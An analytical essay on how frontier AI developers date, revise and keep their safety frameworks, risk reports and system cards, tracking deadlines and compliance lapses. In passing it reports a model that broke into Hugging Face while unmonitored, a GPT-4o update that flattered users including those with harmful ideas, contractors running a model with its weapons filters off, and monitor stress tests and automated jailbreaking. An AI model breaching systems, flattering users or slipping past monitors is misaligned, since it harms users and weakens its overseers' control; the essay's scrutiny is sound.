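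A new version of a framework can also retain much of the old one. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023, even though it had published version 2 in April 2025. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis written when version 2 came out, described the new version as more sensibly structured and clearer in its thinking about tests and safeguards. Both descriptions could be fair if OpenAI reorganised the framework but kept most of the underlying approach. In that case, much of the policy is older than the 540 days since version 2 was published.

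Companies can also change their safety practices without changing the date on their framework. OpenAI's framework still carried its 2025 date when the company tightened its monitoring of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI now requires monitoring on all such training for models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring software samples every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

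Readers need to compare the texts as well as the dates. Anthropic's page helps by offering redlines, copies with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy. It has none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two big rewrites. A redline of a complete rewrite would probably be unreadable, but readers are left to find the largest changes themselves.

### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 had 265 days to publish a framework before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

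Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before the signing, and Google DeepMind had published its first framework four days before it. Naver and Magic followed during 2024. In February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, xAI and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, published theirs around the time of the summit. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its framework six days before the summit opened.

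That cluster is good evidence that a fixed public date can get a company to publish. Six companies released the same kind of policy in the same month, though they had most of a year to do it, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The deadline probably worked because it was the same for everyone and fell on a day when ministers and journalists would be asking about it, neither of which is true of a private annual review.

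Nvidia also published a framework, though it is unclear whether it did so by the summit. That brings the total to twelve of the twenty signatories. Six others had published nothing that METR counted as a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline:

- 01.AI
- Inflection AI
- MiniMax
- Mistral AI
- Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi
- Zhipu AI

It is debatable whether IBM and Samsung met the deadline. IBM's summary of its existing practices is not a framework for managing severe risks, so on a strict reading the company missed it. Samsung's framework covers on-device AI, which is very different from the systems that the Seoul commitments were mainly about.

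Of the six, Inflection has a better excuse than Mistral and Zhipu, which continued to release large models. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit and was no longer much of a frontier developer. The commitments were voluntary, so no signatory faced a penalty for missing the date.

Companies could also do very little and still meet the deadline. The Seoul commitments required them to publish a framework by the summit, and xAI published a draft.

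### xAI's three months

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dated its draft Risk Management Framework 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. It described the document as a draft and said that it planned to release an updated version within three months. That made the new version due by 10 May.

The day passed without a new version or any public explanation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out the lapse, and TechCrunch reported it on 13 May. According to the Midas Project, the earlier draft applied only to unspecified future models and did not explain how xAI would identify risks and put safeguards in place.

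xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, on 9 July, with the replacement two months overdue. It published the new version on 20 August 2025, 102 days late.

xAI set the deadline itself, many companies had made no promise so exact, and xAI did eventually publish. A hurried version in May might have been worse than the one published in August, but xAI could have posted a short note in May with a new date and a reason. The delay also meant that the final framework was not available to guide the launch of Grok 4, and guiding launches is presumably one purpose of a safety framework.

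The case is unusually easy to judge because xAI promised a specific document by a specific date. If it had only promised to "review" its draft within three months, outsiders couldn't have told from its silence in May whether it had kept the promise. This gives companies a bad incentive to make vague promises, because clear ones make them easier to embarrass.

### Early changes at Anthropic

Regular revisions are only reassuring if they leave the policy at least as good as before. Anthropic's version 2.0 is a mixed case. It added a capability threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development, along with new governance measures. It also relaxed a number of rules, and Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog:

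- Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between full assessments to six months, so that testing would be less rushed.
- It stopped requiring tests specified in advance. Staff instead had to argue, from whatever evidence was best, that a model was far enough from a threshold. Its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.
- It no longer treated an early ability to copy itself and adapt as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. A model with that ability would instead get more tests, because Anthropic had decided that the level it first chose did not justify the stricter standard.
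- It dropped a required safety margin, under which tests were supposed to leave room for a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic could not predict capabilities well enough to know whether a test provided that margin.

These reasons are sensible, because a rule that nobody can apply accurately offers little protection and a fixed test may miss a danger its designers did not foresee. But the changes also replaced commitments outsiders could check with judgments they had to trust. An outsider can see that a company skipped a named test, but can't easily tell whether it overestimated its model's distance from a threshold.

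Version 2.1, by contrast, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold into two levels.

Version 2.2 then narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from those the standard had to stop. A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Such insiders may be very hard to stop, but the company made the change in the same month that it began applying the standard, so it did not have to meet the harder version.

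If we judge a company by the wording in force on the day a duty falls due, Anthropic did not break its promise here, because the new footnote had already taken effect. This test is limited, because a company that sees it is about to break a promise can change the wording before the deadline.

### The pledge that version 3.0 dropped

When Anthropic relaxed its testing rules in 2024, it stressed that it was keeping its central commitment. Version 2.2 of the policy still included a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Under a footnote carried over from version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026.

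Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances. These apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
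| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover the most worrying situation, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, even if it cannot show that its own model is safe. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the table, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it remained free to do so. It had always been free to pause, but the old policy required it to unless it used the footnote to lower its requirements.

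Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

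The company could have kept the pledge and written the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, so it chose to change the rules openly before reaching the higher levels. This is a better defence than inconvenience, because a pledge that a company expects to break has little value, and secretly weakening the requirements would have been worse.

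However, the argument does not fully support Anthropic's position. If adequate safeguards are impossible for one company, the old policy's default was not to build the model. Anthropic's real objection must be that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. That may be true, but it is a judgment about competition, which the difficulty of writing good safeguards does not establish.

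Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, listed the change among reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. He described version 3 as abandoning the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei replied with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering biological content and supporting California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot to do these things, but thought that other considerations had compelled it to act in several cases.

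Amodei's list is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. It does not replace the pledge, which was meant to bind the company when it would rather not make them.

Later in 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company had raised the standards it wanted to meet first. The delay shows that Anthropic was still willing to slow down after dropping the pledge, but it was only six weeks long, and the current policy did not require it.

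Version 3.0 also strengthened the framework by introducing the regular Risk Reports and public safety goals and by requiring outside review in some circumstances. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request such reviews and approve the reviewers. It is harder to tell whether version 3.3 strengthened or weakened the framework. It changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons so that, Anthropic said, it would better track the threat of concern. Overall, Anthropic now promises to explain more, but it commits to stopping in fewer situations.

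### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025, six months after Anthropic's footnote first appeared. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that real-world risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

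The reasoning is about marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still hinder legitimate users.

The rival's model might be harder to use, less reliable or soon withdrawn, and then a second source of help would matter a great deal. OpenAI would also be judging the risk when it had a commercial reason to relax. Staying more protective than the least careful developer is a low bar, and if every company followed the same rule, one reckless release could lower every company's protections to slightly above its level.

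The requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is the most useful condition because it would give outsiders something to check, though they might still struggle to measure how much had changed. AI Lab Watch complained that version 2's sections on safeguards do not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It still judged version 2 clearly better than version 1, partly for its emphasis on the risk of misaligned models inside the company.

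Version 2 also removed persuasion from the list of risks. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In his thezvi post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that many problems with persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to OpenAI's earlier Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. It is difficult to see why such a model could not cause severe harm.

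Google DeepMind's latest revision mostly tightened its framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by Frontier Risk, a newsletter linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI, praises the lower capability thresholds and a higher security standard for dangerous models. The new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The assessment criticises the new lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which differs from the critical threshold only in referring to "significant" instead of "severe" harm. Google DeepMind does not explain how the two differ in practice.

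Even under this stricter version, Google DeepMind may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if other developers apply the same level to comparable models.

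All three leading developers allow themselves to take competitors' behaviour into account, with different checks. OpenAI must announce any adjustment. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report when the marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, it must also describe its reasoning in that report. Google DeepMind does not promise public notice. It could relax a safeguard because of a rival's model without publishing a new version of its framework, so the version dates would not show the change.

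## Safety reports on time, late and missing

Anthropic has kept to its schedule for periodic safety reports, though it has published only two so far. Most of the late and missing documents in recent years were system cards, which companies had promised to publish for new models, usually without saying how soon. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a major model or product weeks before its safety document, and OpenAI released one model without a system card.

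### Two Risk Reports, 171 days apart

Anthropic published its first Risk Report on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. The policy sets a minimum of three months and a maximum of six between reports. Anthropic published the second on 14 August, ten days before the deadline. The third is due between 14 November 2026 and 14 February 2027, and Anthropic does not appear to have published it as of October 2026.

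Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated both the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk that they would help small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. Since this was the first report, Anthropic left the review of past decisions and safety goals to later ones.

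Anthropic tried out the format before promising a schedule. Its pilot report on sabotage (Anthropic, 2025) assessed risk as of early summer 2025, relying largely on evidence up to 20 August, when Anthropic finished the main draft and sent it for review. The report came out in late October, when that evidence was more than two months old.

When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Its policy at the time required such a report only for models past a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage report for the model anyway on 10 February 2026, within days of release. Publishing a report is sensible when a company can't reliably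 tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### What the coverage date changed

Before version 3.4 of the policy introduced coverage dates on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's staff had to keep updating a Risk Report until it was nearly ready to publish. They can now stop up to 30 days earlier, and may add newer information without promising that it is complete. The policy's introduction still reflects the old rule, describing Risk Reports as giving the safety profile of Anthropic's models "at the time of publication".

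Thirty days is a short time to complete a report. Anthropic's experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then have to approve it. Much of the drafting presumably takes place before the coverage date, but the writers still need a cutoff for new information.

For the August report, Anthropic chose a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days before publication and one week after the new rule took effect.

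| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes the first Risk Report |
| 8 July | The coverage-date rule takes effect |
| 15 July | Coverage date of the second report |
| Later in July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the second report, on the last day that a 15 July coverage date allows |
| 24 August | The six-month limit expires |
| 14 February 2027 | The third report is due |

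The 30-day rule was therefore tighter than the six-month one. Anthropic had ten days left before the report would have been late, but waiting the full ten days would have required a coverage date of 25 July or later. That would probably have brought Opus 5 into the report and required much more analysis. There is no sign that the company chose the date to avoid this, and any coverage date excludes whatever comes just after it. Still, when the report came out, it did not cover the newest model available to customers.

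The cut-off works differently for models that Anthropic uses only internally. The company has to include such a model if it was in use on the coverage date and if, by publication day, staff have concluded that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. The report therefore had to cover a model in use on 15 July even if staff reached that conclusion only on 10 August. If a model entered use on 16 July, the company could leave it out whatever its risks, although it might have needed a separate analysis within 30 days.

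The discussion of misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developer did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Model 2 scores about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars, and that Anthropic has not run its full set of pre-deployment tests on Model 2.

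In a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz estimates that 1.5 points is only about a month of progress, but points to a much larger gap on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic could conclude from the index that Model 2 was nothing new, or from the research test that a separate analysis was due within 30 days.

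Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so it may never publish a system card for the model. Without the periodic report, the public might not have learned that Model 2 exists.

Mowshowitz commented that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. The complaint is fair, and outside comment takes even longer. METR published its assessment of one section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 20 October, 67 days after the report and 97 days after its coverage date. By then Anthropic had released a more capable model than any in the report.

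The new rule is probably still an improvement. Under the old one, readers could not easily tell how recent a claim was, and staff had a reason to avoid looking into anything that came up in the final week. With a stated cut-off, readers know which events to look up elsewhere. Anthropic could partly fill the gap between the coverage date and publication by adding a one-page list of the models it released in that time.

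### On time and wrong

The February report was on time, but one of its main ratings no longer held by the time of the next report. Anthropic had rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. Its bioweapon filters had been off on those platforms since May 2025, about nine months before the report.

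Roughly 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off the logging of suspicious conversations as well as the blocking, so the February report had no logged warnings to draw on. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. In August it changed its February rating from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other problems of this kind exist.

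Publication dates could not have revealed any of this. They show that a company produced a document when it said it would, but not whether it examined the right things. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a different part of the February report, which was published on time, did not adequately support its conclusion.

The episode also shows that when a company publishes safety reports at intervals, the public can be left unaware of a problem until the next report. Anthropic ended the gap in April 2026 and disclosed it in a report on 14 August, at least three and a half months later. Also in April, the company learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained that model within 90 minutes of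 finding out, but its account of the incident appeared in the same August report.

Under its policy, Anthropic was allowed to wait, because departures from its described safeguards are generally reported in the next Risk Report. If the company had used the shortest interval allowed, that report would have been due on 24 May, and the public could have learned about both incidents within two months. Anthropic may have had good reasons to investigate for longer, but it was able to contain a problem in 90 minutes and could have published a short notice about it in less than four months.

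A deadline can also cut short work that would have improved a report. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check the misalignment section for omissions, which took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 wrote, among other criticisms, that one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported and that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said these two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

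That was probably the right choice. Reviewers always find something to improve, so a company that delays whenever they do will delay every report. Readers were also better off with the criticisms attached than with a more polished report in September. The company left ten days unused, which makes lack of time a slightly weaker excuse, though using them would have meant changing the coverage date.

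The August report's completeness is harder to judge. Anthropic redacted its entire account of an incident that Mythos 5 rated among the most informative about model alignment. In its review, the model argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. Readers at least know that something is missing, because version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of Risk Reports, thought that the company had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, provided that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

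### Periodic reports at other companies

No other frontier developer appears to publish anything quite like a Risk Report on a fixed schedule. Google and Microsoft have issued annual reports on responsible AI, but these mainly describe company-wide principles, tools and procedures, and do not show how dangerous each company believes its current models are. Anthropic has also begun a broad annual report. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against its charter, and the technical problems of AI safety are one of the report's five themes. The next edition is due in 2027.

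OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that it launched on 14 May 2025. The page gives models' scores on four kinds of test:

- whether they refuse to produce harmful content;
- whether they resist jailbreaks;
- how often they make up facts;
- whether they follow the right instructions when a user's conflict with the developer's.

OpenAI said that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub would let the company keep sharing results afterward. It said it would update the hub periodically and when it made major updates to its models.

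The hub was a good idea, but its update schedule is weak. "Periodically" sets no date, and OpenAI decides which updates are major, so even a long gap between updates would not clearly break the promise. To tell whether the hub is current, readers have to compare the models on the page with those OpenAI offers to customers and check when each set of scores appeared. The comparison is even harder if the page lists an old version of a model under a familiar name.

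Even a perfectly maintained hub would leave out most of what a Risk Report covers. The four tests concern everyday safety, and a model could do well on all of them while becoming much better at helping an expert build a weapon. They also don't cover monitoring inside the company or the security of its model weights. OpenAI itself presented the hub as a snapshot, not a full account of its safety work.

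### Four disputed releases in 2025

Well before 2025, companies had promised to publish safety reports on important new models. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google and OpenAI, made a voluntary commitment to the White House to publish reports on all significant public releases of models more powerful than the best then available. The reports were to cover capabilities, limitations and the results of safety tests, but the companies set no deadline for publishing them. xAI was not among the seven, but it later signed the Seoul commitments, which call for public transparency about how a company carries out its safety promises.

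Four releases in 2025 tested how much these promises meant.

| Product | Public release | First safety document | Delay | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | It had finished its safety tests before launch |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | – | It was not a frontier model |
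| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | An adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Deep research is an agent that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI offered it first to subscribers on its most expensive personal plan, and published the system card on the day it opened the product to cheaper plans. The card said that OpenAI had completed its testing and internal reviews before the first launch. If so, only the publication of the results was late. Those results would still have been useful to outsiders while the first customers were using the product, because OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

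The delay was short compared with the one for GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model on 13 May 2024 and published its system card 87 days later, on 8 August.

Google had a weaker excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It told TechCrunch that the model was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Delaying a full report may be reasonable while a few testers try a prototype, but Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and opened it to free users within days. People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The card Google published in April was only about six pages long, and outside experts complained that it did not mention the company's own Frontier Safety Framework.

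Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the release. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Both positions are arguable because the signatories promised transparency but set no deadline for it, which makes a 22-day wait easier to criticise as bad practice than as a breach.

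OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card and told TechCrunch that none was coming because the model was not a frontier model. This argument is partly persuasive, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models and the White House commitments covered only models that went beyond the existing frontier. But OpenAI was selling GPT-4.1 as a clear improvement in coding and following instructions, and developers would build products on it. A two-page note comparing its test results with GPT-4o's would have taken little work. OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub a month later, on the day it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT.

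Grok 4 is the most troubling of the four cases. Elon Musk presented it as the smartest AI in the world, so xAI could not easily claim that it was too minor to need a report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but the company did not publish the results at the time. xAI published the model card and its overdue safety framework on the same day, after customers had been using the model for 42 days. Until then, the public had neither the company's final rules nor evidence that the model met them.

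None of these companies had promised to publish by a deadline, so none clearly missed one, which is partly why the disputes were not resolved. Critics pointed to the launch dates, while the companies argued over words such as "experimental" and "frontier". A promise to publish a report by the day any member of the public can use a model would have settled three of the four disputes immediately. The fourth, over GPT-4.1, would still have depended on which models the promise covered.

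### The 2026 releases

The record for 2026 is clearest at Anthropic, which has published substantial documents alongside its leading models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, the day the company announced the model. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, the day they were released. In it, Anthropic (2026) describes them as two forms of its latest and most capable language model.

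The model described in the September card came out 18 days after the August Risk Report and 48 days after that report's coverage date. If the model was significantly more capable than those Anthropic had already analysed publicly, the company had to provide a separate analysis, which it could include in the card.

Google has improved the content of its reports since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses the model against the thresholds in the company's safety framework, which the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card did not mention.

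OpenAI promised in its compliance framework of May 2026 to publish details at launch, so a 23-day wait like the one for deep research would now be late for any model the framework covers. OpenAI could still respond as it did for GPT-4.1 and say that a model isn't covered. An outsider checking the company's record should therefore list all its releases first and then look for a report on each, because starting from the published system cards would miss the models that never got one.

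The date on a report's cover can also be misleading, because the company may post the document on a later day or replace the file without changing the date. An archived copy of the web page is better evidence, particularly when the dispute is over a day or two.

### Changes after release

Anthropic's policy sets no schedule for revising system cards when they go out of date or turn out to contain mistakes. The company does revise them, sometimes within days, and lists the changes at the front.

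Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 10 April, three days after publication. According to the changelog, the original version gave the impression that testers had attacked the whole monitoring system to look for weaknesses, when they had attacked only one key component. Anthropic also narrowed a passage about future risks and specified which datasets it had used.

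Anthropic revised the June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 at least twice. One revision followed a change to the protections against using Fable 5 to develop other language models. Anthropic had originally described these protections as different in kind from the model's other safeguards. It edited the card to say that this difference no longer existed, and marked some concerns about model welfare as applying to the earlier version.

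On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card's executive summary, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the full analysis said "very low". The mistake overstated the company's assessment of the risk. It mattered because many people read only the summary, and the difference between the two ratings is significant. When Anthropic deliberately moved its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, much of the press coverage led with the change. In the same June update, the company admitted that it had described a grading change on one benchmark that it had not yet applied to the published scores.

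These entries are good evidence that Anthropic corrects its documents and tells readers what changed. There are too few of them to establish how often it missed a needed correction. A changelog may be short because little has changed since launch or because nobody has checked.

OpenAI often publishes an addendum instead of editing the original card. It did this in 2025 when it added image generation to GPT-4o and when it released a coding agent based on its o3 model. An addendum leaves the original card unchanged and has its own date, which makes the history easy to follow. But someone who finds only the original card may not realise that an addendum exists.

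Both methods can miss smaller updates. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it markedly more flattering, including towards users with harmful ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The model's name did not change, and its system card from the previous August did not explain the new behaviour. OpenAI later said that it had not been testing specifically for flattery before deployment, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future. A log of model changes would be more useful here than a revised card every few months, because the episode was over within days.

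Revisions complicate outside review too. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). The updated version accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public report. METR said it would revise its review again if the final text contained anything that materially affected its opinions. Anyone who quotes the review therefore needs to check which version of the report it covers.

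## What companies admit about their own compliance

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had been three days late in finishing its latest round of tests of its models' dangerous capabilities, which its policy called for every three months. Outsiders would probably never have found out otherwise, because only a company's own staff can see whether it meets internal deadlines like this one.

The late tests were one of four shortfalls that Anthropic listed after reviewing its first year under the policy.

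| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days late | The extra time produced better tests, and the policy had defined the interval ambiguously | It clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without updating the policy | The policy only arguably required an update, and the new tasks were a stronger test | It removed the ambiguity |
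| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | The risk of a serious underestimate was low | It began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show the required sixfold safety margin | Nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence | It changed the policy to reflect this |

The missing techniques were more worrying than the three-day delay, because leaving them out can make a dangerous model look safe, while a late test still gives the right answer. These basic techniques included letting a model attempt a question many times and keeping its best answer, and asking it to reason step by step.

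In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the text of its policy. It also resolved to track its compliance better. The three changes may have been right, since nobody had written such a policy before and some of the rules were bound to work badly. But Anthropic itself concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk and that the policy needed more flexibility.

### From three months to six

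Under the first policy, Anthropic had to retest its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months of post-training improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, so doubling both is a fourfold increase. The three-month limit covered improvements that effective compute doesn't include, such as better prompting and new tools.

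Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger and doubled the time limit between tests from three months to six. Anthropic still had to test sooner if it trained a much larger model, so the change mainly affected models that were already in use and improving without a big new training run.

In 2024 Anthropic's teams roughly estimated what three more months of better elicitation might do, with no further pre-training. They gave a model about a 30% chance of passing the early-warning line for copying itself and adapting, and the same chance of passing at least one of the lines for weapons of mass destruction. These estimates were informal, and Anthropic had set the lines well short of real danger, but the estimates suggest that a model could look noticeably different after three more months.

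Anthropic said in its changelog that the three-month interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and over improving their methods. This is plausible. If a full round hypothetically took eight weeks, quarterly testing would leave five weeks to improve the tests before the next round, and six-monthly testing would leave eighteen. The missing elicitation techniques are also consistent with teams being rushed.

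Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days and then extended the interval from three months to six. An overrun that short might justify a two-week grace period, but it is a poor reason to add three months. Anthropic could also have kept a quick automated check every three months and required the full round of tests every six, which would have given its staff more time without leaving a model untested for half a year.

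Anthropic's reason for the longer interval is sound, but it depends on the company's own account of how its teams worked, and the company gave that reason only after missing the date.

Anthropic has since dropped the interval altogether, and its policy page has no second review of this kind. The company explains policy changes in later entries but does not report whether it met the six-month limit while it applied.

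### The Roadmap as a dated test

In the 2024 review, Anthropic chose which lapses to report after the fact. It has less choice with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, because it publishes goals and target dates in advance, and readers can see when a date passes without a result. The table draws on the update log in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) and the archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

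| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April | Met, according to an entry of 2 April |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July | Declared met on 8 July |
| Study a highly secure research environment | 15 May, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", according to an entry of 19 October |
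| Build a prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September | Met, according to an entry of 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty participants do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October | Retired on 19 October |

Anthropic had closed seven goals by 19 October. It counts six as met, one of them after moving the date, and it dropped the seventh. It replaced two of the completed goals with more specific ones. The security projects led to two of the later goals in the table, and the policy proposals led to two more, due in December 2026 and January 2027. Five goals are still open.

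The postponed goal concerned how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the internet. The first phase was to list the necessary components and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic pushed it back by four and a half months to put the staff and money into broader security improvements. Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

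Moving people to more urgent work is a better reason for a delay than being unable to do the job, but outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies, since a company that is short of staff can describe almost any delay as a change of priorities. Anthropic's explanation is more credible here because it announced the new date beforehand and named the work that would benefit.

By October the company had built prototype environments, measured how much they slowed work, and drawn up an inventory of controls. It admitted that it had prioritised other work over the corresponding physical security. "Broadly achieved" seems fair for the first phase, which required an inventory and an analysis, but less so for the whole project, whose description included physical controls.

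The evidence for the jailbreak goal is more specific. Anthropic compared its automated attacker with bug bounty participants on eight questions, each against three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system matched the best human submission in one of the 24 pairings and beat it in the other 23. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. However, the goal was to match the participants' collective abilities, and together they might have found a wider variety of weaknesses than the system did. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account.

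The retired goal had several parts. Anthropic kept its public constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, up to date, and it used interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments. It tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

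Stopping a redundant check is reasonable, but the more limited testing is harder to excuse because Anthropic said in the original goal that it would need more of this work before it could call the testing thorough. "Retired" is therefore a generous label for a partly missed goal, and Anthropic applied it 18 days after the target date. The next Risk Report should show whether Anthropic counts the goal as changed or missed.

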